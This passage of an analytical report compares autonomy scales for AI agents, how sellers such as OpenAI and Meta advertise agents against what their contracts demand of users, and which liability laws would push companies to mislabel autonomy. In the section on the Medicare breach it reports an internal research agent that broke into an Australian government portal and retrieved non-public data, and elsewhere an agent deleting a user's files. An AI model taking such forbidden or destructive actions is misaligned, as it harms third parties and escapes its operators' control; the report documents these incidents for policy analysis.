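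Even human involvement was hard to score. The paper describes two of the applications, Dream Team and GraphRAG, as each having one component that consults a human and others that don't. Yet Dream Team got the highest autonomy score for this attribute and GraphRAG the lowest, perhaps because Dream Team used the human as a fallback and GraphRAG used the human as its main source of input.

Scoring an agent's autonomy by inspecting its code is cheap and safe, since nobody has to run the agent, which could be dangerous. Cihon and colleagues hope the method will help organisations assess risk and clarify liability, but a score has no legal effect. Feng and colleagues object that inspecting code can't show how an agent and its user interact. Inspectors also need access to the code, which companies with closed products may refuse.

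### Permission from the organisation that uses the agent

In the proposals above, the developer or an outside expert usually assigns the level. In several 2026 frameworks, the organisation that deploys the agent does so. *Separating Capability from Permission* (Zheng, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes one from ExxonMobil that uses two scales. Reviewers first grade what an agent can do, from C1 to C5. This grade limits the autonomy they may allow it, from A1 to A5. They then use a risk questionnaire to choose the allowed level. If the risk is too high even at A1, the company should not deploy the agent in its current form.

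ExxonMobil's framework puts advanced coding agents at C4. At A3, an agent may act if a human approves the action, if someone can reverse it, or if the company has another way to limit the damage. A coding agent is therefore A3 while it asks for approval before each command. It could remain A3 when it runs unattended, as long as every change goes into a source-control system that can undo it. If some of its commands were irreversible, it would need A4.

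Zheng and colleagues say that SAE-style scales mix capability with permission. This is only partly fair. The higher SAE levels require certain abilities, so one number covers both capability and permission, but a very capable car can still be Level 2.

ExxonMobil has a reason to grade its own agent's autonomy carefully, because it would suffer many of the consequences if the agent damaged a plant. A company has less reason to do so when it uses agents on its customers, who would bear more of the harm.

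Liu and colleagues attach clearer consequences to the autonomy level. In their framework, an organisation chooses one of Feng's levels for its agent and scores twelve kinds of risk from 1 to 3. An L5 agent automatically goes into the high-risk tier, where controls can include outside validation, continuous monitoring, reports to regulators and board approval. An organisation could avoid this automatic classification by choosing L4, but a score of 3 on any of the twelve risks would still put the agent in the high-risk tier.

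The organisation also assigns those scores, and one score can change an agent's tier. In one of their own examples, Liu and colleagues place a typical agent for purchases and payments in the medium tier and give it a 1 for authority to act, which their rubric reserves for agents that only read or advise. The rubric gives a 3 for "full transaction execution authority", which would have made the agent high-risk. They acknowledge that different users may score the same system differently.

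Other frameworks set permissions for individual tasks. In *The Security Autonomy Matrix*, Zeltser (2026) has a security team record each workflow's autonomy level, who is responsible for it, and when the permission expires. In *Agentic Autonomy Levels*, Osmani (2026) tells engineers to decide what level each task should have and what checks would justify it. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) has five levels, A0 to A4. An A2 agent needs approval before a consequential action, an A3 agent can act alone within set limits, and an A4 agent can also delegate to other agents.

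### Scales from public bodies

The clearest scale from a public body is in *The agentic AI landscape and its conceptual foundations* (2026), an OECD working paper. Lassiter and Bent reproduce its four levels of "action autonomy". At the first level, the system can only make recommendations. At the next three, it can act after a human approves, act unless a human stops it, or act without any human involvement. The paper is meant to inform research and policy, and imposes no duties on developers.

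The University of California, Berkeley, has published a risk-management profile with six levels of autonomy, L0 to L5. According to PPC Land's *UC Berkeley unveils framework as AI agents threaten to outrun oversight*, users at the top level are observers, as in Feng's scale.

Governments have also issued guidance on using agents. Singapore published a framework for companies in January 2026, according to MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026). The Australian Government's *Agentic AI addendum* requires government agencies to assign human accountability for decisions that result from using agents. In the United States, the standards institute NIST announced an initiative on agent standards in February 2026, and Digital Policy Alert's *AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026) lists it as still under deliberation. No public body appears to have issued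 an autonomy scale for agents that lawmakers use the way they use J3016.

### One coding agent, many levels

The table grades the coding agent before and after the programmer changes the setting. Most grades are interpretations, because few scales cover this exact case.

| Scale | What it grades | Who assigns the grade | Asks before each command | Runs unattended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morris and colleagues | The AI's role | Nobody specified | Consultant (2) | Expert (4) or agent (5) |
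| Feng and colleagues | The user's role by design | Developer, with a third party to certify it | L1 by definition, perhaps L4 by the test | L4 or L5 |
| Kasirzadeh and Gabriel | Capacity to act without direction | The researchers, in their examples | A.2 | A.3 or A.4 |
| Mirsky | Independence, including knowing when to hand over | Outside researchers, in *Agents of Chaos* | L2 | L2 |
| Cihon and colleagues | Human involvement, one of five scores | Code inspectors | Lower | Higher |
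| Zheng and colleagues | Permission | The organisation using the agent | A3 | A3 or A4 |
| Zheng and colleagues | Capability | The organisation using the agent | C4 | C4 |
| *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization* | Independence in acting | The organisation using the agent | A2 | A3 |
| OECD | Human control over actions | Nobody specified | Low | Medium or high |

Mirsky's scale and ExxonMobil's capability scale give an agent the same grade whether or not it runs unattended, because they measure abilities that don't change with the setting. Most of the others give a higher grade when the agent runs unattended, but the size of the increase varies. The grade on the OECD's scale depends on whether anyone is in a position to stop the agent, while the grade on a separate ExxonMobil scale depends on whether someone can undo the damage.

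Even the same label can mean different things on different scales. An A3 agent at ExxonMobil may need approval for every action, while an A3 agent in *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization* can act without it. A seller could truthfully describe the unattended coding agent as L2 to a regulator and L5 to a customer without naming the scales.

### What the scales take from J3016

Most of these scales, like J3016, sort systems by what is left for the human to do. ExxonMobil's nicknames for its levels, which include "hands on", "eyes on" and "mind off", resemble the car industry's informal terms. But few of the scales have anything as precise as J3016's operational design domain, though an autonomy certificate would apply to one environment. The scales also lack a clear equivalent of J3016's rule for prototypes.

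Of the proposed scales, the one by Feng and colleagues is closest to J3016 in letting the developer decide a system's level. It defines autonomy by how the developer designed the agent to operate, just as a car's SAE level depends on how the manufacturer intended it to operate. Without an autonomy certificate, other people would have to accept the developer's account of that design.

Design intent is an even weaker guide for agents than for cars. A Level 2 driver who stops watching the road is misusing the car under the maker's instructions, but a programmer who goes to lunch while an agent runs commands unapproved is using a setting the developer provided. The developer could still describe the agent by its default setting, which requires approval for each command, even if most customers turned that off. Inspecting the shipped code would confirm the default but wouldn't show how customers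 use the agent.

Defaults still matter because many people keep them. Cihon and colleagues found that application developers readily used AutoGen's default arrangements for human oversight, though one application, Composio, consistently overrode the default of running code in a protected container. If the organisation using the agent assigned the level, it could account for such changes, but it may also want a low level, and it often knows less than the developer about how the agent works.

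Engin and Hand (2025), in *Toward Adaptive Categories*, argue that fixed levels are no longer enough on their own for systems that change this easily. They would instead track changes in a system's authority and independence. That would describe the coding agent better than a single label could when its setting changes, but it would be harder to print on a product page or write into a law.

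## What sellers of AI agents advertise and what their contracts say

Companies that sell AI agents rarely place them on any of these autonomy scales. They describe an agent's independence on its launch page and the user's duties in the terms of service, which few buyers open. Tesla had to explain its system to a regulator, but most agents need no permit, so the contract is usually the closest equivalent to an autonomy level filed with a regulator.

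### OpenAI's Dots

OpenAI launched its personal agents, called Dots, on 29 September 2026. Each one has its own cloud computer and keeps working after the user closes ChatGPT. *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (Forlini, 2026) reports that a Dot can browse the web, send emails and make purchases, depending on which accounts the user connects. Individual customers first needed a plan costing at least $100 a month, but on 2 December OpenAI added Dots to its $20 plan.

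OpenAI's launch page, *Introducing dots*, describes Dots as "remarkably capable, always-on agents built to handle everything". One heading reads "Dots can work on their own", and a later one reads "You're always in control". Both can be true, because a user can control an assistant by deciding in advance what it may do. According to OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026), published the same day, users define what a Dot may do alone and can add their own rules, and a separate check takes place before it acts.

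OpenAI changed its contract the next day. *OpenAI Service Terms*, a page from the terms-tracking service ConductAtlas, summarises the new duties. Users must give a Dot clear instructions, set appropriate limits and monitor its actions, and they are liable for the transactions it makes for them. This is only a summary, and the exact wording would matter in a dispute. "Liable for transactions" could mean only that the user has to pay the shop for whatever the Dot ordered, or it could also mean that OpenAI owes the user nothing if the Dot ordered the wrong thing.

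An OpenAI clause from May 2026, quoted by ConductAtlas, makes users "solely responsible for the actions you take using Apps", the outside services they connect to ChatGPT. OpenAI wrote the clause before Dots went on sale. If a Dot decides to send an email through a connected account, it is unclear whether the user "took" that action.

On its safety page, OpenAI says that handing continuing work to a Dot leaves users with more time for what matters to them, but users who met their duty to monitor by watching everything a Dot did would lose most of that time. OpenAI makes occasional checks easier. Keverenge (2026), in *OpenAI brings its always-on Dots AI agents to ChatGPT Plus users worldwide*, describes a profile page that lists a Dot's current work, background monitoring and finished tasks. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026), a Dot can also text its owner with updates. Checking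 the profile once a day would be enough to correct a poor list of apartments, but not to stop an email that the Dot had already sent.

The news story *OpenAI is testing Dots personal agents* (Dent, 2026) described agents that work "without any supervision or assistance", but OpenAI had told users to expect results back to review. A buyer who read only the story could easily think OpenAI had promised more than it had.

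#### Purchases

OpenAI's advertising and terms agree best on purchases. *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (OpenAI, 2026), dated 13 November, says that every purchase by an agent requires a security check. According to Steele's *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases* (2026), the user reviews the items, sees the total, chooses a card and approves the payment with a fingerprint or face scan. The user is therefore liable for something they have seen and agreed to. OpenAI's advertising examples also require the user's approval. In *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, dated 2 December, a Dot finds that a television its owner bought is now $300 cheaper, but starts a refund request only once the owner approves.

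OpenAI may have added the approval step to satisfy card companies rather than out of fear of lawsuits. It built the wallet with American Express, Mastercard and Visa, which probably wanted evidence that the cardholder had agreed to each payment. The cards' usual protections still cover eligible disputes, but a customer who used a fingerprint to approve buying the wrong television may find it harder to dispute the charge than someone whose card was stolen.

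Steele also reports that OpenAI expects users to delegate more to their agents over time. If the company removed the approval step and kept the liability clause, users would be responsible for purchases they had never seen.

OpenAI also limits what it pays when it is at fault. The general terms of use it adopted in December 2024 for most countries outside Europe capped what a user could recover at the greater of $100 or the amount they had paid for the service in the previous twelve months. If the same cap applies to Dots, a freelancer who had paid $20 a month for a year and lost a $5,000 contract because a Dot sent a client the wrong file could recover at most $240, unless consumer law overrode the cap.

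### Meta's Muse

Meta announced its own personal agent, Muse, on 8 September 2026. According to The Next Web's *Meta launches Muse, a personal AI agent*, Muse is supposed to read the user's email, book travel, fill in forms, negotiate, and pay with the user's card. Like a Dot, it keeps working in the cloud after the user closes the app.

A second agent, Sentinel, can allow an action by Muse, block it, or require Muse to ask the user first. Gear Live (2026) quotes Meta as saying, "Nothing Muse does reaches the internet unless the Sentinel approves it." So Meta has given part of the supervision to software it runs itself. The nearest equivalent in the car industry is a driving system that cannot be switched on outside the roads it was designed for.

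Meta's AI agent, Muse, stops to ask the user before it sends an email or spends money, according to PPC Land's *Meta puts an AI agent that buys things inside WhatsApp*. In Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026), Meta's executives said that people who have to approve every small action may start approving requests reflexively, which can make the product less safe. Muse therefore asks about more sensitive actions and goes ahead with lower-risk ones that the user has already authorised. Feng and colleagues had raised the same worry, but sellers rarely concede it about their own products at launch.

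Axios also mentions Summer Yue, a Meta employee who wrote on X that a different agent, OpenClaw, had deleted files from her Mac. Her account suggests that people who work on AI can't always stop an agent in time either.

Meta offers buyers some protection when a purchase goes wrong. Muse pays through Link, a checkout service from the payments company Stripe. The Paypers' *Meta launches personal AI agent with Stripe-powered checkout* says that Link covers lost or damaged items, price drops and returns on eligible purchases. Free returns would help if Muse bought the wrong shoes, but not if it negotiated a bad contract or booked a non-refundable flight for the wrong day.

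Meta is blunter about responsibility on Moltbook, its social network for AI agents. AiNews' *Meta updates Moltbook terms to make users liable for AI agent actions* reports that under Moltbook's March 2026 terms, users are solely responsible for what their agents do or fail to do. Those terms do not govern Muse. Meta has a better reason to disclaim responsibility on Moltbook, where people bring agents it may know nothing about, than for Muse, which it designed, hosts and checks before each action.

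### OpenAI Presence

Businesses can buy agents to do work they would otherwise give to employees. OpenAI (2026) introduced one such product, Presence, on 22 July as a "battle-tested" way of "putting AI agents to work" with a buyer's customers and inside its business. The agents can answer questions, resolve issues, use the buyer's systems, "take approved actions", and pass a case to someone else. The buyer decides what an agent may do, when it needs approval and when a person takes over.

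This advertising is confident, but it describes limited autonomy. OpenAI mentions approvals and handovers in the main product description, where a buyer will see them before signing. A business can also assign trained staff to supervise the agents during working hours, which someone with a $20 subscription can't do.

The business takes on responsibility in return. According to ConductAtlas' *OpenAI Business Terms*, a software-written summary of terms captured in August 2026, a customer is responsible for everything its affiliates do under its account, and fees are generally non-refundable. Neither provision is unusual in business software. But a shopper who gets a wrong answer from the business's agent has not agreed to these terms and cannot supervise the agent.

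| | Dots | Muse | Presence |
|---|---|---|---|
| How the company describes it | "Always-on agents built to handle everything" (September 2026) | A personal agent that keeps working after the user closes the app (September 2026) | Agents that "take approved actions" (July 2026) |
| Who supervises it | The user, with a separate check before it acts | Sentinel and the user | The business that buys it |
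| Who approves purchases | The user, every time | The user | The business decides which actions need approval |
| Who bears the cost of mistakes | The user is liable for transactions, with card protection for eligible disputes | Link covers some problems with purchases | The business answers for its affiliates' use of its account |

### Is this the car pattern?

Of these agents, Dots most closely resembles Tesla's old advertising. OpenAI advertises it as an agent that handles everything, but its terms make the user responsible for monitoring it. Tesla, however, told buyers that it had designed its system to need no action from the driver, while telling the California DMV that the driver had to supervise. OpenAI advertises the user's control and the agent's independence on the same page, and it built an approval step into purchases.

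With cars, it was hard to tell whether a company filed at Level 2 to avoid liability or to avoid permits. Agents like Dots and Muse need nothing like California's permit for autonomous vehicles, so avoiding permits is a much weaker motive and liability is a more plausible reason for the monitoring clause in OpenAI's terms. But software companies have routinely disclaimed responsibility for how people use their products since long before agents existed. OpenAI may also ask users to monitor Dots because the agents make mistakes, in which case the clause is accurate advice as well as legal protection.

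Three products, two of them from the same company, are too few to show how common this is. They are also prominent, and their makers expect journalists and lawyers to read the launch pages closely. A small company selling "digital employees" to estate agents attracts less scrutiny and may make bolder claims.

The 2025 AI Agent Index (Staufer et al.) covers many more products, but it predates Dots and Muse and doesn't compare advertisements with contracts. It found that developers published much more about what their agents could do than about their safety. Developers disclosed no internal safety results for 25 of the 30 agents, and there was no information about outside testing for 23. The index classed 13 agents as operating at frontier levels of autonomy, and developers had published safety evaluations of the agent's behaviour for only four of them.

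These figures mean that a buyer usually can't check whether an agent needs as much supervision as its contract demands, or more. If an agent makes a serious mistake once in ten thousand actions, glancing at its activity log each evening may be reasonable, but if it makes one in every fifty, the user should approve nearly every action in advance. The figures don't show that the agents are unsafe, because a company may run tests and keep the results private.

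### Sellers that regulators have punished

American regulators have acted against several sellers for exaggerating what their products can do. The clearest case involving autonomy claims is Presto Automation's. The company sold a voice system that took orders at restaurant drive-throughs. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices what companies tell investors, issued an order against it on 14 January 2025. Presto had said that its product eliminated the need for human order-taking, but the SEC found that the vast majority of orders taken by Presto's own version of the system needed human intervention. The SEC also found that until September 2022 every unit in commercial use had run on another company's speech recognition technology, which Presto had not disclosed.

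Presto settled without admitting or denying the findings and agreed not to break the same rules again. The SEC imposed no fine, citing the company's cooperation and poor finances. Customers may have had few complaints, since a person listening in can correct a misheard order. Investors had more reason to object, because a restaurant chain can add software to a thousand more branches cheaply, but if most orders need a person, wage costs grow with every branch.

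In April 2025, three months later, prosecutors brought a criminal case over a similar claim. They charged Albert Saniger, the founder of a shopping app called Nate, with defrauding investors who had put more than $42 million into the company. Saniger had said that Nate's AI could complete purchases on shopping sites by itself, much the same service that Dots and Muse now sell. The indictment alleges that the share of purchases it automated was effectively zero, and that contractors in the Philippines and elsewhere completed them by hand.

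DoNotPay, by contrast, had too few people involved. The company advertised its subscription service as "the world's first robot lawyer". In September 2024 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer-protection law, alleged that DoNotPay had never tested whether its output was as good as a human lawyer's, and had hired no lawyers to check it. One feature was supposed to find hundreds of kinds of legal violation on a small business's website from only the customer's email address. DoNotPay settled for $193,000. The final order, from early 2025, also required it to notify past subscribers and barred it from claiming, without evidence, to perform like a real lawyer.

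Air AI sold software that was supposed to replace human staff on sales and customer-service calls. The FTC sued the company and its owners in August 2025, alleging that they had misled small businesses about how much they could earn with it and had failed to honour a refund guarantee. Some customers lost as much as $250,000, according to the FTC. Air AI also advertised the software's autonomy, but the case centred on earnings and refunds, so it is weaker evidence about autonomy labels than the Presto order.

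Presto paid no fine, and DoNotPay paid less than many companies spend on one advertising campaign. In the profit model, penalties of that size would rarely outweigh the extra sales from a bold claim. A criminal charge against a founder is a much stronger deterrent, but prosecutors must prove intent and will bring few such cases.

All four cases depended on statements that somebody could check, such as how many orders needed a person or whether a lawyer had reviewed the output. "Built to handle everything" is much vaguer, and American courts often treat such boasts as sales talk that no reasonable buyer takes literally. None of the four cases depended on a gap between what a company advertised and what its contract asked of the user.

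### When the user cannot supervise

Suppose a shopping agent buys its owner the wrong television. A contractor in a call centre may have chosen it, even though the company had told investors that no people were involved, as prosecutors say happened at Nate. Software may have chosen it, but it makes such mistakes far more often than the company advertised. Or the agent may be as good as the company claimed, but it placed the order at three in the morning under a standing permission, and the contract required the owner to monitor it.

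The owner has the wrong television in each case, but an investigator would need different evidence for each. Payroll records would reveal the contractor, and a few hundred test purchases would reveal the error rate. Neither would help with the three o'clock order, because the product did what the company said it would. For that order, the investigator would have to check how many requests for supervision the agent sends, how much each one explains, how long the owner has to answer, and whether anyone can undo the action afterwards.

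Companies can also use human workers behind the scenes without deceiving anyone. Waymo has told Congress how its remote staff help its cars. A company that disclosed its call centre to customers and investors would be selling a partly human service honestly, though its agent would be less autonomous than a rival's.

If an agent takes 200 actions a day and its user needs 30 seconds to understand each one, reviewing them all would take 100 minutes, which is probably longer than the errands would have taken the user. If the agent asks about only the 20 most sensitive actions, the reviews take 10 minutes, but the user never sees the other 180. Meta chose this kind of sensible compromise for Muse. A contract that still held the user responsible for monitoring all 200 actions would require something the product's design discourages.

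Purchases through Dots and Muse do not have this problem today, because the user sees and approves them. It is less clear that emails and other actions users authorise in advance avoid it. OpenAI and Meta could use their own records to check how closely users supervise, by measuring how long people look at a request before approving it and how often they refuse. If nearly everyone approves within two seconds, few of them are reading the requests.

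## Who is liable when an AI agent does harm, and which rules would distort its label

An agent's terms of service determine who pays for harm, but only between the company and the customer who accepted them. Third parties, such as a job applicant whom an employer's agent rejects or a business whose files a stranger's agent deletes, have to rely on general law.

With cars, many of the company's duties begin at Level 3, and in some countries the driver's responsibility shrinks there too. A liability step is a point at which responsibility for harm moves abruptly from the user to the company, and it gives companies a reason to care which side their product falls on. Some laws that apply to AI agents contain a similar step, but several important ones don't.

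### Laws without a step

California has the most direct rule. AB 316, now section 1714.46 of the California Civil Code, bars defendants who "developed, modified, or used" AI that allegedly harmed someone from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The definition covers any AI that "varies in its level of autonomy", so the same rule applies to a program that drafts one email and an agent that runs unattended for a week. Maggy Krell, the assemblywoman who wrote the bill, called it a "simple but powerful guardrail" in her office's *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm* (2025).

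The law firm Baker Botts, which dates the rule's start to 1 January 2026, calls it narrow. Defendants can still dispute causation and foreseeability and argue that other people were at fault, according to the text in FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code*. Suppose an agent that manages the heating in a mountain cabin turns it off during a cold week, and burst pipes cause $50,000 of damage. The developer can't blame the agent, but it can argue that the owner had agreed to monitor the agent and ignored three alerts. If a jury puts 60 percent of the blame on the owner, the developer owes $20,000. A low autonomy label would support that argument, much as the Level 2 classification probably helped Tesla in *Benavides*.

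A company whose AI agent has caused harm might want to exaggerate the agent's independence in court, so that the harm looks like something nobody at the company did. AB 316 removes that incentive, which carmakers never really had. Under a related rule in Connecticut, employers have been unable to use AI as a defence to discrimination claims since October 2026, as Mills (2026) reports in *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims*.

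In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, which a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia decided in February 2024, the airline argued that it was not liable for what its chatbot had told a customer. Jake Moffatt had asked the chatbot about bereavement fares after his grandmother died. It told him that he could buy a ticket and apply for the discount within 90 days, but the airline's policy did not allow applications after travel. The tribunal took Air Canada's argument to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called this "a remarkable submission". It found the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation and ordered it to pay C$812.02, including interest and fees.

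The chatbot had linked to a page with the correct policy, but the tribunal saw no reason why a customer should check one part of a website against another. That reasoning should worry a company that relies on a disclaimer elsewhere on its site. But the decision doesn't bind other courts, and the chatbot only gave information. An agent that bought the wrong ticket would also raise the question of what its user had authorised.

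The European Union's revised product-liability rules apply to products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853* gives the same date as the deadline for member states to write the rules into national law. The rules cover software as well as physical goods, according to EUbusiness, and DataGuidance's *EU* notes that the developer of an AI system counts as its manufacturer. Victims don't have to show that the company was careless, but they must prove a defect, damage and a link between them. Courts can presume some of this when the technology makes proof excessively difficult.

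The European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) lets individuals claim for injury, damage to property, and the loss of data they don't use professionally. Someone could therefore claim if an agent deleted their family photographs, but probably not if it ordered the wrong television. Companies cannot exclude this liability in their terms of service.

The Directive contains no autonomy threshold. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect, and the European Parliament's summary, *Liability for defective products*, lists presentation and labelling among the factors a court should consider. Bold advertising can raise the standard an agent has to meet. A modest label might lower it somewhat, but a court would weigh the label along with the other factors. A company therefore gains much less from claiming one autonomy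 level lower than it would under a rule with a threshold.

### Laws that depend on who decides

The EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, has a cut-off between "high-risk" systems and others. Providers of high-risk systems must manage risks, keep technical documentation and design for human oversight, among other duties, and can be fined up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover if they don't. The Act lists high-risk uses, such as hiring, credit scoring and access to public benefits. Whether a system falls within one of them depends on its "intended purpose", meaning the use the provider intends.

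A system for a listed use is also exempt from the category if it poses no significant risk, for instance because it performs only a narrow procedural or preparatory task. The provider makes that assessment itself and must document it. This gives a company a reason to say that its agent prepares decisions for people when the agent actually makes them.

J3016 also relies on the maker's intent, but the AI Act makes that intent easier to check because a regulator can find the intended purpose in promotional material, sales statements, instructions and technical documents. A company that advertises an "AI recruiter" would have trouble convincing a regulator that the product only tidies up CVs. The exemption also excludes systems that profile people, so software that ranks applicants by their personal characteristics stays high-risk even if a recruiter approves every rejection.

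General-purpose agents are harder to classify. A seller can advertise an agent for all kinds of office work but rule out hiring in the instructions. If an employer then uses it to screen applicants, the employer may have changed the agent's purpose and taken on the provider's duties. This is fair if the seller didn't intend that use. But a seller that expects many employers to use the agent for hiring anyway can still sell to them and leave them with the provider's duties.

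The high-risk duties were due to start in August 2026. The European Commission proposed a delay in November 2025, and in May 2026 EU lawmakers provisionally agreed to move the start to December 2027 for uses such as hiring and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Companies therefore have little experience of classifying agents under these rules, and regulators have had few chances to challenge their classifications.

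#### When a person approves the result

An older European law, the General Data Protection Regulation, has a threshold tied more directly to automation. It restricts decisions that have legal or similarly serious effects on people and are based "solely" on automated processing. Suppose an agent sorts 400 job applications and recommends rejecting most of them, and a recruiter approves the whole list in ten minutes, an average of 1.5 seconds per application. The employer would want to say that a person decided, because then the restriction would not apply.

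European regulators' guidance requires a human reviewer to have real influence over the result. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a German credit bureau, SCHUFA, was itself making an automated decision when it produced a score that lenders relied on heavily. A company can still benefit from adding a human reviewer, but it has to show that the reviewer affects the result.

New York City's Local Law 144 requires annual bias audits of hiring tools that "substantially assist or replace" human discretion. Under the city's rules, a tool does this if the employer relies on its output alone, gives the output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule human conclusions. The employer is in the best position to know how much weight the output gets, and can avoid the audit by concluding that its recruiters give it less weight than this.

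Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, searched the websites of 391 employers for the documents the law requires. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. Some of those employers probably don't use such tools, and others may have ignored the law, so the figures don't show how many described their software as less influential than it was. Outsiders can't tell these cases apart when employers decide for themselves whether the law covers them. The penalty can reach $1,500 per violation per day, but Mills reports that a state audit in December 2025 found problems with the city's enforcement.

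American medical-device law draws a similar line. Some software that advises doctors is not regulated as a device if, among other conditions, its maker intends doctors to be able to review the basis for each recommendation rather than rely mainly on the software. A company could move a capable diagnostic agent across that line by redesigning it so that doctors can check its reasoning, or by adding an explanation screen that busy doctors will rarely read.

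#### Mobley v. Workday

An American judge has drawn another distinction in a lawsuit over hiring software. Derek Mobley says he applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday, whose software many employers use to handle applications, and was rejected every time. One rejection arrived at 1:50 in the morning, less than an hour after he applied. He alleges discrimination based on race, age and disability.

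Discrimination law mainly covers employers, so Workday argued that it didn't apply to a software company. In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin let the case proceed on the theory that Workday was the employers' agent in the legal sense, meaning that they had delegated part of their work to it. She reasoned that the software allegedly took part in decisions by recommending some candidates and rejecting others, rather than applying the employers' criteria by rote. Mobley's complaint had cited Workday's marketing, which promoted software that could automatically advance or reject candidates.

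How much software decides can therefore affect whether its maker is liable. Workday now describes itself as "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge", according to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026). On 10 November 2026, it asked the court to reject proposed nationwide classes and to break up a group of more than 15,000 people who had joined the age-discrimination claim. Judge Lin will hear both requests on 9 March 2027. In June, she also allowed claims under California law because Workday is headquartered there, according to Law360's *Workday Can't Knock Calif. Law Claims Out Of AI Bias Suit*.

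Workday has some good arguments. It says there is no evidence that its AI features scored or screened the overwhelming majority of the people who joined. Applicants also reported the same outcomes from 112 employers that had turned on one of the disputed features and nearly 500 that hadn't. No court has decided whether the software discriminated against anyone. Whether Workday's description is an underclaim depends largely on what recruiters did with the scores. The software was advising recruiters if they regularly opened applications it had ranked low, but it was in effect deciding who got an interview if they almost never did.

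### The Medicare breach

In the Medicare case, OpenAI had no customer to blame. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), an internal OpenAI agent that lacked the usual safeguards of the company's public models was researching medical spending on 19 June 2026. After failing to get non-public data from one Australian health agency, it broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved public and non-public data. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records or personal information.

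OpenAI had documented the breach internally by 12 August. It told Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, on 10 September, by emailing an inbox for tips from the public. It later apologised and promised an Australian task force, according to AAP's *OpenAI apologises for Medicare hack, creates task force* (2026).

OpenAI had built the agent and was running it for its own research, so there is little doubt that it was the company responsible in the ordinary sense. Criminal responsibility is harder to establish. OpenAI told Information Age that its models had taken "actions we did not intend". In *Experts say OpenAI should be charged for Medicare attack* (2026), the lawyer Blaine Hattie explains that an AI agent has no legal personality and so can't have intent or knowledge. A prosecutor would have to prove the required state of mind in a person or company. Hattie thought that would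 be very difficult when the agent did something its operator had neither directed nor foreseen.

Associated Press' *OpenAI's Breach of Australian Health Department Website Prompts Rebuke From Prime Minister* (2026) reported that an Australian inquiry would consider whether prosecutors could charge OpenAI. By November it appeared that they could not, since Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) cites a Guardian report that the company will not face criminal penalties. The government published 18 recommendations but not the review's findings, so the legal reasoning is still unknown. It is also unclear whether Australia has asked OpenAI to pay for the repairs and the investigation.

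American prosecutors would face a similar difficulty under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal hacking law, because most charges under it require intent or knowledge (Mills, 2026, *AI Agents Hacking Escapes CFAA Charges Due to 1986 Law*). Johnson (2026), in *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks*, finds no clear answer in existing law. Under these laws, a company is better off if its agent acted independently than if an employee told it to break in. A carmaker has the opposite incentive at Level 3. OpenAI's statement may be accurate, but a less honest company would have reason to say the same thing even if it were false.

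### Where labels are likely to be distorted

Companies are most likely to misstate an agent's autonomy level when the label shifts liability, triggers duties or lets them into a market. Existing rules would therefore affect labels in different ways.

| Law or case | What matters | Is there a step? | Likely effect on the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| AB 316 | Whether the defendant developed, modified or used the AI | No | Small |
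| *Moffatt* | Whether the company misled its customer | No | Small |
| EU product liability | Whether a defect caused damage | No | More modest advertising |
| EU AI Act | The intended purpose, with an exemption for minor tasks | Yes | Lower |
| EU data-protection law | Whether the decision was solely automated | Yes | Lower |
| New York City hiring law | Whether the tool outweighs or replaces human judgment | Yes | Lower |
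| American medical-device law | Whether a doctor can review the basis for the advice | Yes | Lower |
| *Mobley* | Whether the employer delegated part of the decision | Possibly | Lower |
| Hacking laws | Whether a person or company had the required intent | Yes, reversed | Higher, after an incident |

The hiring laws are the best place to look for a split like Tesla's. Employers buy screening software to save recruiters' time, so sellers will want to advertise how much work the software does. But they and their customers can avoid legal duties by saying that recruiters make the decisions.

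Heavier liability wouldn't necessarily distort labels. In the profit model, a company's choice of level depended on how much its costs rose between levels, not on how high they were overall. Wu (2026) reports in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* that a bill from Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts congresswoman, would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers. If it did so at every degree of autonomy, companies would pay more but gain nothing by choosing a lower label. Australia is considering an offence for companies that fail to take reasonable steps to prevent harm by models they develop. Liability for that offence would depend on the company's precautions, so the company would gain less by saying that the agent acted alone.

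A bill from the American senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy would make both operators and developers of AI agents criminally and civilly liable for hacking, as Graham (2026) reports in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*. Operators would be liable for knowingly running an agent that recklessly causes damage. Developers would be liable if they knew, or should have known, that an agent could hack and failed to take reasonable precautions, according to 葉 (2026), in *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊*. Both would then gain less from blaming the agent. But if the final text defined an "AI agent" by how independently it works, companies would have a new reason to call their products assistants.

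Senator Mark Warner has proposed a federal registry of trusted agents that would have to put their users' interests first, somewhat like fiduciaries. CBS News' *Consumers need protection from AI agents, lawmaker says* described the plan in June 2026. A place on the registry could attract customers, so some sellers might exaggerate what their agents do to get in. Others might understate it to avoid the duties. Which happened more often would depend on how much buyers valued registration.

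The autonomy scales themselves could create sudden jumps in legal duties if legislators adopted them. Liu and colleagues place every L5 agent in a high-risk tier. If a law attached expensive duties to that tier, sellers would have a good reason to add an approval button and call the agent L4.

### How agents differ from cars

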